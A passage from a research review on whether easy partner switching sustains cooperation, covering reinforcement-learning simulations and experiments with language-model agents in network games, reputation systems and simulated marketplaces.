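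- If they are not linked, each decides on the basis of its own last move, and a link forms only if both agree.

When two agents play, each also sees the other's last move before choosing its own. Changing a link brings no reward by itself.

The agents use Sarsa, a method that estimates how much total reward will follow each action in each situation. An episode contains 1,500 games, or 30 per agent on average. After each episode, every agent moves its estimates 5 percent of the way toward the rewards it collected. Fan and colleagues varied the number of link reviews per game and ran 200 simulations of up to 200,000 episodes at each setting.

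| Link reviews per game | Link reviews per learning update | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Below 20% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | About 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | 15 to 90 | About 40% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 300 to 1,500 | 100% |

The paper is inconsistent about the review rate at which cooperation becomes complete. A figure caption gives 0.2 reviews per game, one passage gives 0.1, and another lists 0.1 among the settings where cooperation was still incomplete. The pseudocode also swaps the playing and linking steps relative to the description in the text, which fits the reported results.

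### Leaving comes before reciprocating

With one review per game, the agents went through four phases.

1. In the first 500 episodes, most learned to defect.

2. Up to about episode 7,000, more and more agents learned Out-for-Tat, and they also learned to accept links with any stranger. Defectors had a reason to want strangers, who might be new victims.

3. Between episodes 7,000 and 10,000, with Out-for-Tat now dominant, the number of agents playing Tit-for-Tat rose sharply.

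4. After that, Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation took over. More than 80 percent of agents cooperated by episode 20,000, and eventually all did.

Fan and colleagues argue that agents learn Out-for-Tat before Tit-for-Tat because its benefits come sooner. An agent that leaves a defector avoids losses in its next few games. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator scores 3 points instead of the 5 it would get by defecting, and it makes up the difference only if partners respond well later. Few partners do so while most of the population defects. Out-for-Tat reduces the losses of agents that cooperate, which gives them time to discover Tit-for-Tat. Once Tit-for-Tat is common, defectors score less and have a reason to change. Leung and Turrini's opting-out learners also learned to leave defectors before they learned to cooperate.

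The agents accepted everyone and sorted partners afterward, so they did not have to recognize good strangers before linking to them. That is useful for a market in which a supplier's card contains little information about its conduct. But each agent could see a partner's last move, even if that move had been against someone else. A defector that changed its name after every game would have no visible last move. The result therefore depends on agents keeping their names for at least one more game, an assumption that is inconsistent with the fourth view.

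### The two sides of the V

Cooperation was high at both very slow and fairly fast linking and low in between. The two high points seem to have different causes.

When agents had at least 0.2 reviews per game, they could drop defectors soon enough for cooperators to avoid most of the damage. This is the selective switching described by active linking. At 0.01 reviews per game, agents had too few chances to drop defectors, defectors kept relatively many neighbors, and most agents learned to defect.

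At the 0.001 setting, the whole population had only one or two reviews per episode, so any given pair came up about once in 3,300 episodes. Over a long run, agents still cut most of their links, leaving the network much sparser than at the other settings. Fan and colleagues attribute the high cooperation to this sparsity, citing earlier work on networks with few neighbors. An agent with 99 neighbors meets each of them about once in three episodes. An agent with three neighbors meets each about ten times per episode, so its rewards depend much more on how those particular partners respond to it.

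The left side of the V therefore supports the graph view, because cooperation there seems to depend on having few neighbors and keeping them for a long time. A run that started from a fixed, sparse network would show whether those two conditions are enough. Agents without reviews had to keep all 99 neighbors throughout, which helps explain why cooperation was below 20 percent with no reviews but 95 percent with almost none. The no-review condition amounts to random matching in a well-mixed population, so it does not test small fixed neighborhoods.

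The V means that an operator who modestly increases switching could reduce cooperation. Agents might do well in stable pipelines or in a market with rapid selective switching, but worse than in either if they can change partners only occasionally. The learners cooperated least at speeds in the middle of the range, whereas participants in the experiment by Shirado and colleagues cooperated most at an intermediate speed. The two scales are not comparable, because even 5 percent of pairs per round gave participants more chances to relink between games than most of the learners' slow settings did.

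### How fast the learners' links really were

These simulations had at most one link review per game. Each review picks any two agents, linked or not, so if agents had 20 neighbors on average, a linked pair would play about five games between reviews even at the fastest setting. Fan and colleagues therefore did not test switching as fast as that of the buying agent that leaves each supplier after one purchase.

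The links changed quickly compared with learning. One review per game means 1,500 reviews per learning update, or 30 per agent, so each of the 4,950 possible pairs was reviewed about once every three updates. But a single update changes an agent's estimates only slightly. Between episodes 500 and 7,000, when agents were mostly learning whom to leave, each pair was reviewed about 2,000 times. Links therefore changed slowly relative to the number of games but very quickly relative to real changes in strategy. The same might be true of an agent that made many purchases from each supplier and was rarely revised by its operator.

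Fan and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect cooperation when an agent changes suppliers after every job, unless whoever deals with a supplier next can see that supplier's last move.

Fan and colleagues used one set of payoffs and one learning rate, and they list robustness to such settings as the next thing to study. Learning was also slow, as it was for the opting-out learners. Reaching 80 percent cooperation took 20,000 episodes, or about 600,000 games per agent. If each purchase counts as one game, an agent making 100 purchases a day would take more than 16 years to play that many, but only five months to complete the first phase, in which agents learned to defect. A population that learned while in use could therefore spend most of its existence in phases when cooperation is low.

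### Learning only part of the problem

Earlier studies let programs learn some of these decisions and fixed the rest. *To promote full cooperation in social dilemmas, agents need to unlearn loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) builds on the rewiring model of Santos and colleagues. According to Fan and colleagues, the agents in this study used reinforcement learning to select partners but still copied one another's strategies, and they reached full cooperation. Loyalty here means being willing to keep a partner that defects, as many participants in the human experiments were. Learned partner choice was therefore enough for full cooperation when imitation spread the winning strategy, and the 2025 study removed the imitation.

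Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, gave agents a separate learned policy for each neighbor. The agents had four neighbors on average, though some had many more. They learned from each round of play and reconsidered their links after a set number of rounds. Their payoffs were those of a donation game in which b − c was always 1 and c was at most 0.3, so b/c never fell below about 4.3, which makes the dilemma milder than in most of the experiments above.

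Cooperators formed clusters quickly when they could rewire often. When rewiring was rare, agents had time to judge each relationship, and the network improved gradually. Intermediate intervals between rewirings suppressed cooperation. This resembles the V-shaped pattern that Fan and colleagues found, but here the rules favored cooperators. Only a cooperator whose neighbor had defected could rewire, so defectors could not leave one another to find new victims. Agents that mostly cooperated then looked for others that did the same. The researchers supplied this selective rule, and the agents learned whether to use it.

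Learned rewiring produced more cooperation than a simpler method in which agents reacted to whether recent payoffs met a fixed standard. The gap was widest at intermediate intervals, where judging a partner over a long period matters most. Two markets with the same switching speed could therefore reach different levels of cooperation if their agents differ in how far ahead they look.

### From people to programs

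The finding most likely to carry over to AI agents is that choosing partners matters more for cooperation than how often partners change. People stopped cooperating when experimenters reshuffled their partners, and reinforcement learners defected when matched at random. The finding also follows from the arithmetic of assortment, which does not depend on the kind of agent.

The effect of consent should carry over too, because it comes from the linking rule rather than human psychology. A supplier that accepts jobs from any client under A2A is like Shirado and colleagues' participants, who could not refuse a link. A supplier that requires credentials can turn clients away, as Wang and colleagues' participants could. But refusing a client protects the supplier only if that client cannot return under another name, and none of these experiments let participants change names.

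The switching speeds tested with people do not carry over to AI agents. Each round gave people time to read about past behavior and make a few decisions, and those with many links may have kept bad partners because they couldn't review them all. A program can review thousands of links between two jobs, so it has time to find and drop defectors. Defectors can use the same capacity to approach thousands of cooperators. Where linking is one-sided, faster review may therefore help cooperators little.

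The participants and the reinforcement learners also started out differently. About 65 percent of Shirado and colleagues' participants cooperated in the first round, so switching only had to preserve existing cooperation. The learners began with no preference, soon learned to defect, and had to recover from there. Agents built on language models start with habits from training, and we can't predict from either group's starting behavior how these agents will treat their first partner or whether they will leave one that cheats them.

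## Whether language-model agents choose partners selectively

Easy partner switching helps cooperators only if agents stay with cooperators and leave defectors. Language models learn from text that is full of advice about dealing with cheats, but an agent built on one may not follow that advice. It may stay with a partner that has cheated it, or leave and pick the next one carelessly. None of the experiments below varies how fast agents can switch, so they are evidence only about selectivity.

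### Networks the agents could not change

In early studies of language models in networks, the models could not choose their partners. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated a human experiment using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they told to pretend to be human. The agents played a donation game either with fixed neighbors on a ring or with randomly changing partners. With two neighbors each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6, people had cooperated more on the ring, but GPT-4 cooperated more with changing partners. In larger groups on rings, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of b/c or the number of neighbors.

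Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones do not all behave alike. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models play a prisoner's dilemma that people had played on networks of about 600 players. Cooperation differed widely between models under identical rules. The researchers then tested Llama 4, whose overall cooperation was closest to people's, on fixed networks and on networks whose links they redrew at random every round.

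| Players | Fixed links | Links redrawn every round |
|---|---|---|
| People, about four neighbors each | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| People, 2 to 16 neighbors | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4, about four neighbors each | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 4, 2 to 16 neighbors | 31.4% | 36.1% |

People cooperated less on both networks when their partners kept changing. Llama 4 cooperated less on one network and more on the other, but these differences are only about five points, and more runs might narrow or reverse them. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that the model responded to its neighbors' last moves differently from people, even though total cooperation looked similar. A population of agents can therefore match people's average cooperation without sharing their reasons for staying or leaving.

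The layout of a fixed network can still affect cooperation among such agents. *NetworkGames* (2025), which assigned personalities to its agents, found cooperation less stable on small-world networks, where a few long links connect distant neighborhoods. It attributes this to defection spreading along those links.

### When co-players change

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games, including a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each had instructions to maximize its own points.

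In single games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Populations of newer models may therefore lack the initial cooperation that people showed in Shirado and colleagues' experiment.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation rational in theory. In the repeated game, the same two agents kept playing each other, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, and saw their last three rounds. In another arrangement, each agent met a random new co-player every round and saw that co-player's last three rounds. In a fuller version, agents also saw how the co-player's earlier partners had behaved. The remaining arrangements were mediators and contracts.

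| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Single game | 7% |
| Same co-player throughout | 59% |
| New co-player every round, with its record | 32% |
| New co-player every round, with a fuller record | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

These figures are average payoffs across the four games, not cooperation rates. They are scaled so that 0 percent is what agents would earn if everyone defected and 100 percent is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

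Changing co-players cut the gain by almost half, even though agents could see how each new co-player had behaved. In theory, this record should have been enough. After any round, an agent can expect four more. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round in which others defect in response. It should not matter whether the same partner or a stranger who knows the agent's record punishes it.

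The agents did punish co-players that had defected in the previous round, defecting on them 80 to 100 percent of the time. But they also cooperated less with co-players that had just cooperated than with those that had no record, so cooperating brought little benefit. This is the reverse of newcomer dues, and a defector would benefit from changing its name if it could. Agents lacked a record only in the first round, so some of the difference may come from cooperation declining over time.

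Agents did worse when they had the fuller record. In separate tests on the prisoner's dilemma, shorter histories tended to produce more cooperation. If a marketplace publishes longer records of its agents' conduct, other agents could use them poorly.

Agents in these tests could not refuse or leave a co-player. The result therefore applies to blind switching with records, and an agent that could leave a co-player because of its record might do better.

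### Cooperation without lasting partners

Contracts and mediators worked better than repetition. Tewolde and colleagues tested them in games that the agents played only once. Each agent first proposed a contract or a mediator, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector earns 3 from a cooperator, which gets 0. A contract might require a defector to pay 2 to a partner that cooperated. Defecting on a cooperator would then earn 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector would earn 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the partner did. A mediator might promise to cooperate for both agents if both let it decide, and to defect for an agent if only that agent lets it decide. An agent that refused to let the mediator decide so that it could defect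 would earn 1 instead of 2.

Neither contracts nor mediation depends on partners staying together, so both could suit a market where agents switch after every job. But someone has to enforce the payments or run the mediator, and agents need time to agree on terms with each new partner unless they use a standard contract. Agents also differed in how well they bargained. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 percent of the gain from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 percent. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which lowered the average for mediation.

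Tewolde and colleagues also calculated the effect of users gradually moving to models that earned more. The gain from cooperation rose to 99 percent or more with repeated play, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2 percent in single games. Operators who copy the top earner could strengthen cooperation among agents that keep their partners. The calculation does not cover agents that change partners, so it does not show what copying would do in a market with constant switching.

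### Reputation and the freedom to rewire

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepuNet, a system in which agents keep records of one another and choose their partners. After two agents play, each writes a short assessment of the other with a score between −1 and 1, then decides whether to form or keep a link to the other for future games. Each agent also updates a description of its own reputation and can gossip about partners it liked or disliked. The agents do all of this in response to prompts, without a formula for scores or links.

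The experiments used 20 agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with five runs of each scenario. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the Q-learning studies. In another scenario, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving program, and in a third, they decided whether to honor an agreement with an investor. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds.

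| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation collapsed among the agents in the bottom row even though their network still changed, so a changing network was not enough to sustain it. Reputations made most of the difference. In the experiment on 2,675 people, by contrast, the ability to change links raised cooperation and information about reputations did not. One possible reason is that people judge their partners without being asked to. The agents without reputations also had a memory of past events, so they may have lacked a prompt to judge their partners more than they lacked information about them.

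The experiment has no condition in which agents know reputations but cannot choose partners, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from dropping defectors. Some of it may have come from agents protecting the reputation they had just written down for themselves. Ren and colleagues' snapshots of the network show agents with good reputations clustering together and agents with bad ones becoming isolated, as expected if agents switch partners selectively, but the snapshots come from one of five runs.

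*CoopEval* partly fills this gap. Its agents had records but could not choose their partners, and they achieved only 23 to 32 percent of the possible gain. Together, the two studies suggest that language-model agents need both information about partners and the freedom to choose among them. But the studies used different models, instructions and measures, so a single experiment that varied both information and choice would be much better evidence.

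Removing gossip lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by only three points, less than the variation between runs. In a group of 20, agents soon learn about one another directly. Ren and colleagues also did not let an agent link to someone it knew only from gossip, so gossip could help it drop a partner but not find a new one. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, which would do little to warn agents about a roving defector. Gossip might matter more in a large market, where most suppliers are strangers, but only if agents passed on complaints and defectors kept the same names.

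The result for gossip without reputation is less certain, because it varied by 21 points in the prisoner's dilemma. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 percent when they removed reputations, but this happened only in the runs that also lacked gossip.

The assigned personalities probably made sorting easier. Some agents had instructions to care about collective welfare and others to favor their own gains, so an agent's past behavior predicted its future behavior well. If every supplier ran the same model with a similar prompt, buyers would have less to sort by. An agent whose behavior changed with each new context would also be harder to judge.

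### Agents that can add and drop links

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, gave agents less help. Eight agents played 16 rounds of what the researchers call a public goods game, although its payoffs are those of a donation game with b/c = 2. Each agent began with $1.00. Cooperating cost it 5 cents per neighbor and gave each neighbor 10 cents. After each round, the software offered the agent a neighbor to drop or a non-neighbor to add, and the agent decided based on that other agent's last action.

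The agents ran on four small language models, and the games started from a small-world network, a random network, or a network with a few well-connected hubs.

| Agents | Small-world start | Hub-based start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| All Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| All Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Two of each model | 66% | 70% | 76% |

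Cooperation ranged from 19 to 100 percent depending on the model and the network. But the study has no control group with fixed links, so it cannot show whether or how rewiring affected cooperation. Mistral agents, for example, might have cooperated in every round on any network.

The small-world start also left little to rewire. In the mixed groups, agents began with an average of 6.25 neighbors out of a possible seven. This rose to 6.5 by the third round and stayed there. With eight agents, that is 26 of the 28 possible links. The two Phi-3 agents defected in 72 percent of rounds. To cut them off completely, the other six would have had to drop or refuse 12 links. Only two links were missing, so the agents did not isolate the most frequent defectors. Fardnia and colleagues do not report how often agents could review a link, so some may have wanted to drop links but had few chances.

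The other starting networks had more room to change, but agents in them also added many links. The average number of neighbors in mixed groups rose from 3.5 to 5.75 with the hub-based start and from 2.5 to 5 with the random start. These agents mostly gained partners, as did many of the people in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Agents in a market with thousands of possible partners could not link to nearly all of them, so sorting might work differently there.

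Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on random networks to wider interaction among agents. However, those networks also started with the fewest neighbors per agent, which could explain the result equally well. Some of the defection in dense networks may also have come from agents that could no longer afford to cooperate. An agent with six neighbors pays 30 cents a round to cooperate, so if all its neighbors defect, it has only 10 cents left after three rounds, and the rules then force it to defect.

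Cooperation depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. It averaged 65 percent with neutral instructions, 89 percent when agents were told to maximize their own wealth, and 93 percent when they were told to maximize everyone's. This 28-point range is wider than the 10-point range between starting networks in the mixed groups, so an operator might change an agent's behavior more by editing its prompt than by changing how it finds partners.

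### Whom agents choose as collaborators

Agents may also choose partners selectively, but for qualities other than cooperation. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied networks that grew from four agents to 100, in which agents answered questions together or debated one another. An agent sent a message to a possible partner, which then decided how much text, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning to devote to the connection.

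The networks showed preferential attachment, meaning that types of agents that already had many connections attracted still more. When two models from the same family competed, the stronger one usually became more central. GPT-4.1, for example, had more influence than GPT-4.1 mini. But roles could outweigh ability. Agents assigned to explain answers became more central than agents assigned to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

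Part of this effect is built into the simulation, which selects the candidates each agent sees partly in proportion to the communication their type has already attracted. If one type makes up half the agents but has 70 percent of the communication, between 50 and 70 percent of the candidates will be of that type, depending on how much exposure the settings guarantee to everyone. An agent with no preference between candidates would still form most of its new connections with the leading type. This can magnify a lead, but it does not explain why explainers generally got ahead of verifiers, so the agents' own choices must have contributed.

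These agents shared a task and had nothing to gain from defecting, so the study does not test whether they would avoid a cheat. Connections in its networks could only form or strengthen, so no agent could leave another. The study does show that agents respond to how a possible partner presents itself. In a market, a supplier that wrote persuasive explanations could attract many clients before its work had proved reliable. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found a related danger in their networks, where false claims from central agents spread further.

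Such concentration is a problem for the well-mixed model. Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers defect and one popular supplier gets 30 percent of all orders, with the rest spread evenly. About 7 percent of orders go to defectors if the popular supplier cooperates, and about 36 percent if it defects. A well-mixed model would give 10 percent in both cases. A graph of small, separate neighborhoods would fit no better, because buyers throughout the market share the same popular supplier.

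### Comparing offers or taking the first

An agent could avoid bad suppliers by comparing several offers before it buys. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Some agents represented customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and others represented businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one.

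The agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, chose the first proposal from contractors 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. The order of businesses in the search results affected choices much less, at least for the stronger models.

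Agents did not choose better when they had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but did not choose better. When Bansal and colleagues instead gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents may therefore choose partners more selectively from a directory that screens suppliers well than from one that lists as many as possible.

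False advertising also misled some agents. GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid more to businesses that falsely claimed to have awards or satisfied customers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Agents misled this way would have trouble telling honest strangers from dishonest ones even if they did compare offers.

The agents in this market did not learn from earlier purchases, so the study cannot show whether they would return to a supplier that had cheated them. It also used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But a habit of taking the first offer could undo much of the benefit of leaving a bad supplier. Suppose five suppliers answer each request, and the only defector answers first 60 percent of the time because it doesn't check whether it can do the job. A buyer that always takes the first offer gives the defector 60 percent of its orders,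 compared with 20 percent if it chose at random.

The resulting pattern of contacts depends on why some suppliers respond faster than others. If response times vary by chance, orders spread almost randomly, as in a well-mixed population. If one supplier always answers first, a buying agent that starts a new search for each of its 100 daily purchases sends that supplier all 100 orders, and other buyers that search this way also send it all of theirs. These buyers would all keep the same partner even though they could switch freely. In both cases, as long as suppliers accept everyone, a buyer's own conduct doesn't affect which supplier it gets, so there is no assortment.
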